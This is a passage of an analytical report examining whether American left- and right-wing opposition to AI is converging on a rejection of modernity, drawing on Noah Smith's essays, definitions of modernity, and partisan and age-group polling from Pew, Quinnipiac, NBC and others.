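# Anti-AI sentiment on the left and right: is it converging on a rejection of modernity?

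## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Anti-AI sentiment is any negative attitude to artificial intelligence (AI), from worry about its effects to wanting it stopped. In the United States, where most of the evidence comes from, it has taken hold among socialists, trade unionists and environmentalists, and also among religious conservatives and the populist right. The populist right claims to speak for ordinary people against elites, including technology companies. Much of the conflict is over data centers, buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services and that use a lot of electricity and often water. Some commentators think the conflict is about more than AI, and connect it with opposition to vaccines, clean energy and other technologies. The strongest form of their claim is that left and right started from different complaints and are arriving at the same rejection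 of the modern world.

### Smith's argument

Noah Smith, an American economics blogger, makes the boldest version of the technological half of this claim. Smith (2025), in *Are Westerners turning back into medieval peasants?*, lists nine technologies that face a backlash in the United States, the wider English-speaking world and Europe: air conditioning, batteries, renewable power (solar and wind), AI, driverless cars, software platforms, vaccines, weight-loss drugs and lab-grown meat. Smith sees the nine backlashes as a single event, in which Western civilization is turning its back on the technology that made it rich.

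Smith argues that civilizations have turned away from science and technology before. The golden age of Islamic science gave way to centuries of religious fundamentalism, and China under the Ming and Qing dynasties gave up exploration and refused Western technology. But most people in those societies farmed on the edge of subsistence whether or not their rulers cared for science. Technology has made humanity about 20 times richer on average than it was two centuries ago, so a retreat today would lose far more.

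Vaccines are the example Smith works out in detail. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, has written favorably of miasma theory, an old account of disease that germ theory replaced, and has called the polio vaccine deadlier than polio. Florida was ending all vaccine mandates for schoolchildren. Smith points out that measles can keep spreading, even to some vaccinated children, if just 7 percent of parents refuse the vaccine, and counts over 1,400 American cases in 2025 by early September.

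Doubt about germ theory supports Smith's claim, because modern life depends on that science. The rest of the list supports the claim less clearly, since a person can object to a data center without doubting any scientific finding. The list also mixes technologies that made the modern world, such as vaccines, with others that might only make it wealthier, such as lab-grown meat. A society that rejects the second kind stays as modern as it was. Vaccines also don't show the left and right converging, because opposition to them seems to have moved from one side to the other. By Smith's own account, Kennedy spent most of his career as a vaccine opponent on the left and then allied with Donald Trump in 2024, and the American right is now turning against vaccination.

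Smith's alarm rests on the view, set out in *The elemental foe* (Smith, 2024), that poverty is the default condition of humanity and "industrial modernity" (the farms, roads, warehouses, pharmacies and supply chains of rich countries) is the only weapon against it. The system needs constant upkeep, and Smith fears that comfortable people will forget why it exists. Smith makes a similar point in the subtitle of the 2025 essay: technology works so well that people no longer feel they have to believe in it.

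But forgetting is different from rejecting. A complacent person takes modern society for granted and expects it to continue. If a thousand towns each block a data center for their own reasons, the country ends up with fewer data centers even though nobody set out to oppose modernity. So Smith could be right about the effect of these backlashes even if he is wrong about people's motives. Whether left and right are converging on a *rejection* of modernity is a question about those motives.

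Smith writes about a civilization, and the part of the claim about left and right draws on other writers. Day (2026), in *The Left Is Right About AI*, urged readers of The American Conservative not to let polarization prevent careful thought about the technology. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* reports that voters across the political spectrum increasingly want AI regulated, and groups this with resistance to driverless taxis as one "techlash". Neither goes as far as Smith, but it is easy to assemble the strong claim by combining all three.

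### Modernity and its rejection

In *The Consequences of Modernity*, Giddens (1990) used "modernity", as a first approximation, to mean ways of organizing social life that emerged in Europe from about the seventeenth century and later spread over most of the world. Smith dates the break later, to around 200 years ago, when living standards began to climb. This report uses the later date because it examines Smith's claim. Modernity here means the form of society that rests on science, industry, markets and individual choice and that spread from Europe after about 1800. Anti-modernity means rejecting that form of society as a whole. Objecting to one technology, or to the people who control it, does not count as anti-modernity.

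There is some dispute about how far protest falls short of rejecting modernity. The Israeli sociologist Eisenstadt (2000) argued in *Multiple Modernities* that protest has always been part of modernity. In his account, once people stop regarding the social order as given by God or custom, they come to believe that they can deliberately remake it and that everyone may have a say in how, and protest movements become a permanent feature of politics. Socialists and communists shared these modern beliefs while attacking capitalist society. He even classed nationalist and fundamentalist movements with openly antimodern themes as distinctively modern.

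The point about socialists seems right, and it matters for AI because someone who wants the public to own the AI companies is arguing about how to run an industrial society. The point about fundamentalists is more problematic, because if every movement that arises in a modern society is modern, then nobody can be anti-modern and Smith's claim is false by definition. A fairer definition counts anyone who wants to do without industry or modern science as anti-modern, even if they spread that message through a website.

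Historians have also used the word more loosely. Lears (1981), in *No Place of Grace*, applied "antimodernism" to a response to corporate capitalism among middle- and upper-class Americans between 1880 and 1920, and traced how that response fed into the growth of consumer society. This sense is too mild for Smith's purpose because it covers people who were discontented but were not leaving consumer society.

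The quickest way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would satisfy the objector. Someone who would be satisfied by a payment, a safety rule or a change of owner is not rejecting modernity.

### Five attitudes that share a name

Columnists and pollsters often treat largely unrelated attitudes as one. The technology investor Erik Torenberg uses "Luddite", originally the name of English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–17, for anyone who opposes technology, new ways of working or progress in general. He likens the Luddites' ideology to that of the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people in a bombing campaign against modern technology. Other people use the label proudly, and *What would Ned Ludd have to say about artificial intelligence?* (Stening, 2026) describes a group of young New Yorkers who call themselves the Luddite Club. Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech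 Extremists* (2026) objects that US intelligence documents now classify complaints about water, jobs, surveillance and corporate power as "anti-tech extremism", and that this category is so broad that it serves to silence critics.

Jacobin is a socialist magazine with its own stake in the matter, but the complaint is sound, and it applies to AI's opponents too. The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, writes that Americans dislike "AI, data centers, and the Silicon Valley oligarchy", as if these were one thing.

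At least five attitudes are in play:

- **Worry about AI.** This is a feeling about effects, and people can have it while they use AI every day. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recommended an essay by the journalist Nilay Patel on exactly this puzzle, that AI is unpopular while use of the chatbot ChatGPT keeps soaring.
- **Wanting it regulated.** People ask for rules on cars, medicines and banks because they expect to go on using them.
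- **Objecting to who owns it.** Bateman and Merchant (2026), in *A Luddite’s Guide to the AI Economy*, discussed this view on a podcast. Brian Merchant, a journalist who has interviewed hundreds of workers affected by AI, sees bosses using new technology as leverage in a centuries-old struggle with workers. Smith accepts a version of it. Smith, in *The poverty of anti-tech thought*, summed up left-wing criticism as the idea that rich industrialists build technologies with harmful side effects and that democracy should control them more, and agreed with it "in some form".
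- **Refusing to use it.** A novelist may refuse for the sake of the craft and have no wish to stop anyone else.
- **Rejecting modern society.** The English writer Paul Kingsnorth is the best-known current example. In The Spectator's account, Kingsnorth's circle finds technology essentially dehumanizing and means all or most of it, well beyond smartphones and social media.

None of these implies the next. A poll can usually measure only one of them, and sometimes it measures something else. AllSides, a site that compares news coverage across the political spectrum, cites polling from Stanford University in which 38 percent of Americans agreed that AI products "make me excited". The other 62 percent must include many people who are indifferent to AI. The polling company Gallup found in May 2026 that 71 percent of Americans opposed new AI data centers in their own communities, but that figure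 can include people who would welcome one in the next county.

### Four ways to converge

Convergence could mean that the left and right are moving toward the same level of opposition to AI, the same reasons for it, the same demands or the same worldview. Any one of these can happen without the others.

Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, has called for a national moratorium on building data centers. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, introduced a bill that would let local communities veto them, as City Journal reported. Sanders's moratorium would stop construction even in a town that welcomes a data center, whereas DeSantis's bill would not. Yet the reasons on the left and right overlap. Sanders warns that data centers will drive up electricity costs, and a candidate to succeed DeSantis has campaigned against data centers that "jack up our energy bills". Objecting to higher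 electricity costs is hardly a rejection of modernity.

A single poll also cannot show whether two groups have converged lastingly or are only crossing. In a crossing, the groups pass through the same level while moving in opposite directions or at different speeds, and then a gap reopens. Suppose that 50 percent of Republicans oppose a particular use of AI in both 2024 and 2026, while opposition among Democrats rises from 40 to 60 percent. A poll taken when the two parties matched would look like proof of agreement, but by 2026 the gap is again 10 points, with Democrats now more opposed.

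### The argument in five premises

The strong claim comes apart into five premises, and different evidence would count against each.

1. **Opposition to AI is widespread on both left and right.** Polls in which one party's supporters supply most of the opposition would count against this. So would signs that people are objecting to something other than AI, which is what the commentator Matthew Yglesias suspects. Yglesias (2026), in *I’m not convinced the “A.I. backlash” is real*, argued that data center skeptics worry about local impacts.

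2. **The two sides are drawing closer.** A steady gap, a growing one or a crossing would count against it. To find out, pollsters have to put the same question to comparable samples over several years.

3. **The opposition extends to other modern technologies.** Here it matters whether the *same people* are doing the opposing. Imagine that each technology on Smith's list has a separate tenth of the population against it. Nine people in ten then oppose something on the list, and nobody opposes two things. From a distance this would look just like a civilization in retreat. The telling evidence against the premise would be surveys in which opponents of AI are no likelier than anyone else to oppose vaccines or wind power.

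4. **Left and right share their reasons.** This fails if one side talks mostly about, say, wages and the other about the soul. It could also hold in a way that does Smith no good, if what they share is a complaint about electricity bills.

5. **Rejection of modernity explains the opposition better than distrust, self-interest or particular harms do.** City Journal offers a rival explanation: misplaced fear, established businesses that exploit it, and AI executives who keep predicting mass job losses. It also reports that support for driverless cars has surged in San Francisco as more people use them. Opposition that melts with experience, or once a company pays for the damage, counts against this premise. So does opposition that follows distrust of companies or government more closely than it follows views of science and industry.

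The claim depends most on its third and fifth premises. Left and right could both dislike AI, move closer together and even give the same reasons without either side opposing modern society. If the two sides are not moving closer, a smaller claim remains, that each has its own anti-modern wing. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, asked whether the public always reacts this way to innovation. If it does, the present mood may be real without being a *turn* against anything.

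### Four invented cases

A farmer might fight a data center planned for the next field while plowing with a GPS-guided tractor. The farmer is happy to rely on the satellites, microchips and global supply chain behind the tractor, but objects to the data center because of water, noise and land. Gallup would count this farmer among the opponents of AI data centers, but the farmer would probably drop the objection if the data center were built elsewhere. If the farmer still objected to a silent data center 500 miles away that used no local water, the objection would be to AI, but not yet to modernity.

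An illustrator wants AI companies to pay for the pictures they used as training data, the material an AI model learns from. This property claim makes sense only in a society with markets and individual rights. The illustrator wants better terms within the modern economy.

The programmer is a harder case because they want a ban, which seems the most drastic of the three demands so far. They write code with AI tools all day and want governments to prohibit only superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. A person can want chemical weapons banned and still want to keep the chemical industry, and the programmer's reasons may well be technical ones about how such a system would behave.

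Then there is a homesteader who has given up electricity because they believe industrial society was a mistake. No payment, rule or change of owner would bring this person back, and of the four only the homesteader is clearly anti-modern. The belief matters as much as giving up electricity, so someone who disconnected to save money would not qualify. Without more evidence, neither would every member of the Amish, the American religious group that does without cars and home electricity. Prospect describes them as communities that have set limits on which technologies they embrace, which is more selective than rejecting all technology. The homesteader may also be the hardest of the four to find in the politics of AI. The farmer goes to the zoning meeting, the illustrator joins a lawsuit and the programmer signs petitions, but someone who has already left industrial society has less reason to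 argue about its new technologies.

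## Opposition to AI by party and by country

Polls can test the first two premises, that opposition to AI is widespread on both left and right and that the two sides are drawing closer. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, has asked US adults every year since 2021 whether the growing role of AI in everyday life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 people.

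Percentage of US adults who feel more concerned than excited, by age:

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the national rise in worry on Pew's question came between 2022 and 2023. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may be enough to explain it. The figure has since stayed between 50 and 52 percent for four surveys in a row. If a civilization were turning its back on technology, as Smith describes, one would expect worry to keep rising.

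Other series have been less steady. Gallup (2026), in research with Bentley University, found that 40 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31 percent in 2025 and 39 percent in 2026. Quinnipiac University has asked in three national polls, all titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 44 percent in April 2025, 55 percent in March 2026 and 53 percent in September 2026.

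Two pollsters found that opinion of AI clearly worsened between 2025 and 2026, but Pew's figures hardly show the change. Gallup's numbers had fallen by nine points before they rose by eight, so someone relying only on Gallup in 2025 could have concluded that the public was becoming more accepting of AI.

### How widespread and how strong

In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 US adults, 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI, as were 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans. Among Republicans, 52 percent expected AI to do harm in their daily lives and 39 percent expected it to do good. If "opposition" means worry, it is common in both parties, and neither party's supporters account for most of it.

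Fewer Americans want to halt AI development than worry about it. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Respondents also chose among four options for what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent chose to slow down. People who would let development resume after a safety evaluation are not rejecting modernity.

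The worry also seems to carry little weight in most people's politics. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters that the magazine The Argument took between May 29 and June 3, 2026. Of these, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, yet only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Those who expect extinction but don't prioritize AI may feel that nothing can be done about it, or they may tell a pollster it is "likely" without much conviction. Either way, a sincere answer to a poll question about AI can still tell us little about what the person would vote for, or give up, to stop it.

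Different pollsters have reached opposite results on whether American voters view AI favorably. *Most American voters have favorable view of AI* (Barrab, 2026) reports a July 2026 HarrisX poll of 2,011 registered voters in which 56 percent had a favorable view and 36 percent an unfavorable one. NBC News (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters between February 27 and March 3, with a margin of error of 3.1 points, and found that 26 percent had a positive view and 46 percent a negative one. Only the Democratic Party and Iran had a worse net rating in the NBC poll.

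Part of the discrepancy probably comes from people who were neither positive nor negative. NBC's figures leave 28 percent in that group, and HarrisX's leave only 8 percent. That can't explain the whole gap, since the balance of opinion is 20 points positive in one poll and 20 points negative in the other. Opinion could have changed in the months between them, but other polls from the spring and summer don't suggest a swing nearly that large. Comparisons within one poll, or within one pollster's series, are therefore more reliable than any single favorability figure.

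### A crossing by age

Americans under 30 overtook those aged 50 to 64 in concern about AI between Pew's 2025 and 2026 surveys. In 2023, 59 percent of the older group were more concerned than excited, compared with 42 percent of the younger group. The older group's share then fell in every survey, to 47 percent in 2026, while the younger group's rose to 55 percent. The gap was still 17 points in 2024 but narrowed to 5 points in 2025.

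The generations' levels of concern about AI appeared to be converging in the 2025 survey. By the next survey, the young had become more concerned than the middle-aged, though people over 65 remained the most concerned group, at 59 percent.

Polls differ on whether young Americans are now the most hostile to AI in general. NBC reported that voters aged 18 to 34 had the most negative view of any age group in its poll, with a net rating of minus 44, while men over 50 were at plus 2. Semafor reported that nearly half of those aged 18 to 29 in the Gallup-Bentley survey thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 39 percent of all adults. But Quinnipiac found almost no difference between generations in March 2026: 35 percent of Gen Z respondents (born 1997 to 2008) were very concerned, compared with 39 percent of baby boomers.

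*Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports an Economist/YouGov poll in which 22 percent of those aged 18 to 29 expected AI to have a positive effect on the US economy, compared with 17 percent of all respondents. The change that stands out most in the Pew data is the fall in the share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned, from a quarter in 2021, when they were the most enthusiastic age group, to 11 percent in 2026.

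### How the parties came to match

Parties are an imperfect stand-in for left and right. Most Democrats aren't socialists and most Republicans aren't religious traditionalists, so a party average can hide much of the opinion at either end of the political spectrum. But party is what American pollsters record most reliably.

*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports by party the share of Americans who told Pew they were "more concerned than excited" about AI. Among Democrats, the share rose from 31 percent in 2021 to 46 percent in 2023 and 51 percent in June 2025. Among Republicans, it fell from about 59 percent in 2023 (inferred from a reported 9-point drop) to 50 percent in 2025. Both groups include independents who lean toward the party. The 2025 survey covered 5,023 adults and had a margin of error of 1.6 points, according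 to Mahoning Matters, an Ohio news site.

The gap used to be much wider. Tech Brew (2025) reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be more concerned in both 2021 and 2023. That would put Republicans at about 46 percent in 2021. So Republican concern rose by about 13 points in two years and then fell most of the way back, while Democratic concern rose throughout.

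This is the best evidence for the second premise. In 2021 and 2023, worry about AI was noticeably more common on the American right than on the left, but by the summer of 2025 it was equally common on both sides. Similar shares of each party also felt equally concerned and excited, and about one in ten in each felt more excited than concerned. Commentators who wrote in late 2025 that worry about AI had become bipartisan were right.

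The national total barely changed, from 52 percent in 2023 to 50 percent in 2025, because the Republican fall and the Democratic rise largely canceled out. The same could have happened since. Pew's 2026 figures include a breakdown by age but not by party. A national share of 52 percent would result if both parties stood at 52 or, with parties of equal size, if Democrats stood at 62 and Republicans at 42.

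### What followed in 2026

Every other pollster who has reported a party split in 2026 found Democrats more negative than Republicans, usually by a wide margin. In the NBC poll from February and March, 20 percent of Democrats had positive feelings about AI and 56 percent had negative ones. Republicans split evenly, at 33 percent each. Independents were 26 percent positive and 48 percent negative.

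In Quinnipiac's poll later in March, 49 percent of Democrats were very concerned about AI, compared with 28 percent of Republicans. In April, a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,001 registered voters found that 61 percent of Democrats and 64 percent of independents viewed AI unfavorably. The similar figure for independents suggests that hostility to AI has not simply become a left-wing attitude, because people who belong to neither party would otherwise be expected to be much less hostile than Democrats.

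The partisan gap was narrower at first on whether AI was advancing too fast. In a poll of 1,549 US adult citizens on May 9–11, 71 percent said it was (The Economist/YouGov, 2026), including 77 percent of Democrats, 69 percent of independents and 68 percent of Republicans (YouGov, 2026). The margin of error was 3.5 points. In September, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults almost the same question, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent agreed, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans.

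The Democratic figures in those two polls are nearly identical, but the Republican figures differ by 14 points. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. It could come from differences in the pollsters' methods, or Republicans may have become less worried about the speed of AI development over the summer. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that leaders of AI companies had been calling for a slowdown and that President Trump had pushed back, citing competition from China. Trump's position could well have moved some Republicans, but two polls by different organizations can't establish that it did.

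The widest gap is in YouGov's poll of September 18–21, in which 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

In one exception to the pattern, a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84.2 percent of Republicans, 85.2 percent of Democrats and 86.8 percent of independents saw at least some risk from AI for society. The university concluded that AI "continues to be a relatively nonpartisan issue". This finding and YouGov's could easily both be true of the same population, because the Wisconsin figure combines all answers of "somewhat" or stronger, which almost all respondents gave.

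In Quinnipiac's poll, the parties differed by 21 points in the share of people who were *very* concerned about AI, but by only 11 points when the "somewhat" concerned were included. With a still lower threshold, the gap would presumably disappear. Most Republicans and most Democrats are worried about AI, but Democrats are more intensely worried.

### How large the gaps really are

The margin of error that a pollster prints applies to the whole sample. The margin on the gap between two parties is larger, because each party is only part of the sample and each party's figure has its own error. If each party makes up half of the sample, the margin on the gap is about twice the printed one (a factor of √2 for halving the sample and another √2 for comparing two halves). If each party makes up a third, because the pollster lists independents separately, it is about 2.4 times the printed one.

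The table below applies this rule of thumb to the polls with a published margin, treating each party as half of Pew's sample and a third of each of the other samples. A positive gap means Republicans were more negative about AI than Democrats.

| Poll and answer | Date | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Gap (points) | Rough margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop, more concerned than excited | June 2025 | 50 | 51 | −1 | ±3 |
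| Quinnipiac University, more harm than good | April 2025 | 46 | 50 | −4 | ±6 |
| Quinnipiac University, more harm than good | March 2026 | 52 | 59 | −7 | ±8 |
| Quinnipiac University, very concerned | March 2026 | 28 | 49 | −21 | ±8 |
| NBC News, negative feelings | Feb.–March 2026 | 33 | 56 | −23 | ±8 |
| YouGov, advancing too fast | May 2026 | 68 | 77 | −9 | ±9 |
| Labow, developing too fast | September 2026 | 54 | 76 | −22 | ±7 |

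The gaps of more than 20 points are far too large to be due to chance. YouGov's 24-point gap in September would be too, unless its sample was much smaller than May's. The true gaps on Quinnipiac's harm question could both be zero, and the May gap on speed is about as large as chance alone could produce.

Some of these margins are slightly too small. Pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which makes the results less precise, and not all of them include this effect in the margin they publish. Quinnipiac says its 2026 margin of 3.3 points includes it. But its 2025 margin of 2.5 points and NBC's margin of 3.1 points match the standard formula for unweighted samples of 1,562 and 1,000, so the real uncertainty in those two polls is larger.

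Party isn't the widest divide in some of these surveys. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 61 percent of women and 49 percent of men expected AI to do more harm than good, a gap of 12 points, while the parties were 7 points apart. People with household incomes under $50,000 were 19 points more likely to expect this than those with incomes over $200,000.

### Crossing or convergence

On Pew's question, Republican concern was 13 points higher than Democratic concern in 2023 (59% to 46%) and 1 point lower in 2025 (50% to 51%). Of this 14-point change, 9 points came from a fall in Republican concern and 5 from a rise in Democratic concern. If the 2023 survey was about as precise as the 2025 one, the margin of error on the change is between 4 and 5 points, so the shift is real.

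A gap of −1 point, with a margin of error of 3 points, is too small to show whether the lines are crossing or converging lastingly, and the two patterns look the same until the lines meet.

Between 2023 and 2025, worry about AI fell by about 4.5 points a year among Republicans and rose by about 2.5 points a year among Democrats. Two parties moving in opposite directions would pass each other unless something stopped them, so similar levels of worry are weaker evidence of lasting convergence than if both had grown more worried and levelled off together. If both trends had continued at the same pace, Republicans would have been at about 45 percent in June 2026 and Democrats at 53 or 54, a gap of −8 points (Republicans minus Democrats).

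That projection is not very reliable, and Pew's result already suggests it is off. It implies that the national share would have fallen to about 49 or 50 percent, but Pew measured 52. The difference is small enough to be noise, but if it is real, at least one party became more worried than projected.

In a second series of polls, Quinnipiac asked the same question before and after the meeting point. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who expected more harm than good from AI rose from 50 to 59 percent among Democrats, from 46 to 52 percent among Republicans, and from 41 to 58 percent among independents. The gap between Democrats and Republicans widened by 3 points, but the margin of error on that change is around 10 points, so the gap may actually have narrowed. These results fit poorly with a simple account in which Democrats turn against AI while Republicans come to favor it.

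The evidence fits a crossing in the parties' levels of opposition better than a lasting convergence. The parties met on one question in 2025 while moving in opposite directions, and the large gaps in 2026 are all in the same direction. But nobody has yet shown the whole crossing by party on a single question, as the age figures do for age groups. Breaking down Pew's 2026 survey by party would do much to settle the matter. A gap near zero would seriously weaken the case for a crossing, and a gap of minus 10 or more would largely confirm it.

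Either way, this counts against the strong claim, whose second premise requires the left and right to be drawing closer now. They did draw closer between 2023 and 2025, but partly because Republicans became less worried about AI. If both sides had been moving toward a shared rejection of modern technology, Republicans' worry would not have fallen.

### Why the polls do not form one trend

Most of the apparent drop in the gap between the parties after 2025 may not be real. On a single chart, the gap would fall from +13 in Pew's 2023 survey to −1 in 2025, then to −23 in NBC's 2026 poll and −22 in AP-NORC's, which would look like a dramatic realignment.

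Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll shows most clearly how much the party gap depends on the question. Among the same 1,397 people, the gap was 7 points on whether AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives and 21 points on whether they were very concerned about it. That 14-point difference is as large as the change in Pew's gap between 2023 and 2025. A chart that switched from the first question to the second would show a large change in the party gap even if nobody had changed their mind.

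In 2025 EPIC, the energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, asked Americans about the environmental impact of AI. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* puts Democrats 13 points ahead of Republicans in concern, in the same year that Pew found the two parties level on AI in daily life. Democrats are more concerned about the environment generally, and the gap between the parties was smaller for AI than for any other industry in the poll. Comparing a general question from 2025 with a 2026 question that brings pollution to mind would therefore probably show a new Democratic lead even if opinions hadn't changed.

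Pew's question is also unusual in asking people to weigh two feelings against each other. Someone who is very worried about AI and equally excited by it lands in the middle category. It is unclear how that person would answer NBC's question about positive and negative feelings, let alone YouGov's about serious risks. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and concluded that answers depend strongly on which use of AI people have in mind. People tend to support AI that assists human skill, as in medical diagnosis, and to resist AI that replaces judgment or threatens rights, as in surveillance. When a question doesn't specify a use, respondents have to think of their own, and Republicans and Democrats may well think of different ones.

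In 2026 polls, 39 percent of Gallup's respondents and 55 percent of Quinnipiac's said AI does "more harm than good". Gallup asked about society and let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, which 52 percent chose. Quinnipiac asked about respondents' own daily lives and didn't offer that option.

Polls also differ in whom they count as a Republican. Pew counted independents who lean toward a party as part of that party, but NBC, Quinnipiac and YouGov list independents separately. Leaving out the leaners tends to leave more committed Republicans and Democrats, who differ more from each other. Pew, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC surveyed all adults, while YouGov surveyed adult citizens, and NBC and Fox surveyed registered voters. Some people who were Republicans in 2025 were not Republicans in 2023, so concern among Republicans could fall without anyone becoming less concerned,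 if enough AI enthusiasts joined the party and enough worried people left it.

### What moves in a month

Some of these attitudes change quickly. *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026), from the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 46 percent of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45 percent unfavorably on October 1–5. A month earlier, 42 percent viewed it favorably and 51 percent unfavorably.

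Republicans' views of AI swung more than those of the country as a whole. They viewed AI favorably by 55 to 38 percent in December 2025, split 47 to 48 in September 2026, and were favorable again by 54 to 39 in October. Anyone looking only at the September poll would have concluded that Republicans were turning against AI and joining the rest of the country, but their views in October were almost the same as in December. In October, Republicans were 15 points more favorable than unfavorable and the country as a whole only 1 point, so everyone else taken together must still have been unfavorable on balance.

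The dip came in September, when AI company leaders called for a slowdown amid warnings about the technology's dangers, and the recovery came after Trump held a summit with technology companies. It is hard to say whether those events caused the changes, but Republicans' net rating of AI rose by 16 points in a month, which looks more like a reaction to the news than a settled view of industrial civilization.

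The reputations of AI companies have split along party lines more slowly. Axios reports that OpenAI's score in the Axios Harris poll was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap has also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Forty-four percent of Republicans told the pollsters that their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats.

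This is one of the few measures taken both before and after 2025, and it supports the idea that the parties have been moving apart. But it measures a company's reputation rather than attitudes to AI, and Axios's figures show that the two can differ. Anthropic makes much the same kind of product as OpenAI, but its scores among Democrats and Republicans were only 1 point apart, and it ranked 15th of the 100 companies in the survey while OpenAI ranked 68th. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against the use of its technology for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If Democrats disliked OpenAI because it builds AI, they ought to dislike Anthropic too. They seem to be judging who runs a company and whose side it is on. Of the five attitudes, this is closer to an objection to ownership than to a rejection of the technology.

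### Outside the United States

Smith's claim is about the West, so American polls can only test part of it. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked. This is only weak evidence against a single Western turn, because Pew's list also includes countries in Asia, Africa and Latin America. But it suggests that living in a rich country full of AI products doesn't always make people as worried as Americans are.

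Research on the politics of these attitudes covers the United States far more than any other country. Of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 28.3 percent presented research on the US, followed by 9.6 percent on Germany and 9.2 percent on the United Kingdom. With less research from other countries, it is harder to check whether an American party gap reflects a left-right divide or just views of Trump.

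*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) compares German and American opinion on four kinds of AI moderation, which means adjusting AI output, for instance to make it safer or less biased. Green Party supporters in Germany and Democratic Party supporters in the US were more likely than supporters of other parties to favor all four. The researchers interpret this as a sign that people follow signals from their party's leaders.

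That resemblance fits the idea that the left is more demanding about AI in both countries, but it concerns support for rules, which is different from worry. The Greens are also only one part of the German left. The finding therefore doesn't establish that the left is more worried than the right in Germany, let alone across Europe, and Democrats' greater worry in 2026 may be specific to American politics.

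People can also worry about AI and still support its use. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026 in the United States, China, Taiwan and six European countries, including Germany, France and the United Kingdom. It asked about six military uses of AI, from decision support that involves no lethal force to weapons that kill without human control. In every country, people supported the fully autonomous weapons least. But people who saw greater risks in AI were more willing to let armies use it, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They suggest that the reason is strategic necessity, since a person who thinks AI is dangerous may conclude that their own country needs to have it.

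## Whether people who oppose AI also oppose other technologies

The third premise of the strong claim is that people hostile to AI are also hostile to other modern technologies, such as the vaccines, wind turbines and lab-grown meat on Smith's list. Each has opponents, but polls about one technology at a time can't show how much these groups overlap.

### How much two groups of opponents overlap

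Suppose half the public opposes technology A and half opposes technology B. If the two attitudes are unrelated, half of A's opponents will also oppose B, simply because half of everyone does. That makes 25 percent of the public who oppose both. If the attitudes tend to go together, the overlap is larger. Where shares *p* and *q* of the public oppose the two technologies,

share opposing both = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

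*r* is the correlation between the two attitudes. It is 0 when they are unrelated. If the two shares are equal, it is 1 when the same people oppose both. When both shares are one half, the formula simplifies to 0.25 + 0.25*r*. The figures below illustrate the formula and don't come from any survey.

| Correlation | Oppose both (%) | Oppose at least one (%) | Opponents of A who oppose B (%) | Everyone else who opposes B (%) |
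|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 75 | 25 |

A correlation of 0.2 is large enough to interest psychologists, but it adds only 5 percentage points to the overlap, and four in ten opponents of A still don't oppose B. The gap between opposing at least one technology and opposing all of them widens as more technologies are included. If half the public opposed each of the nine technologies on Smith's list and the attitudes were unrelated, 99.8 percent of people would oppose at least one, while about one person in 500 would oppose all nine.

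A poll of 1,000 people could tell a correlation of 0.2 from zero, provided the pollster put both questions to everyone.

### Vaccines and energy

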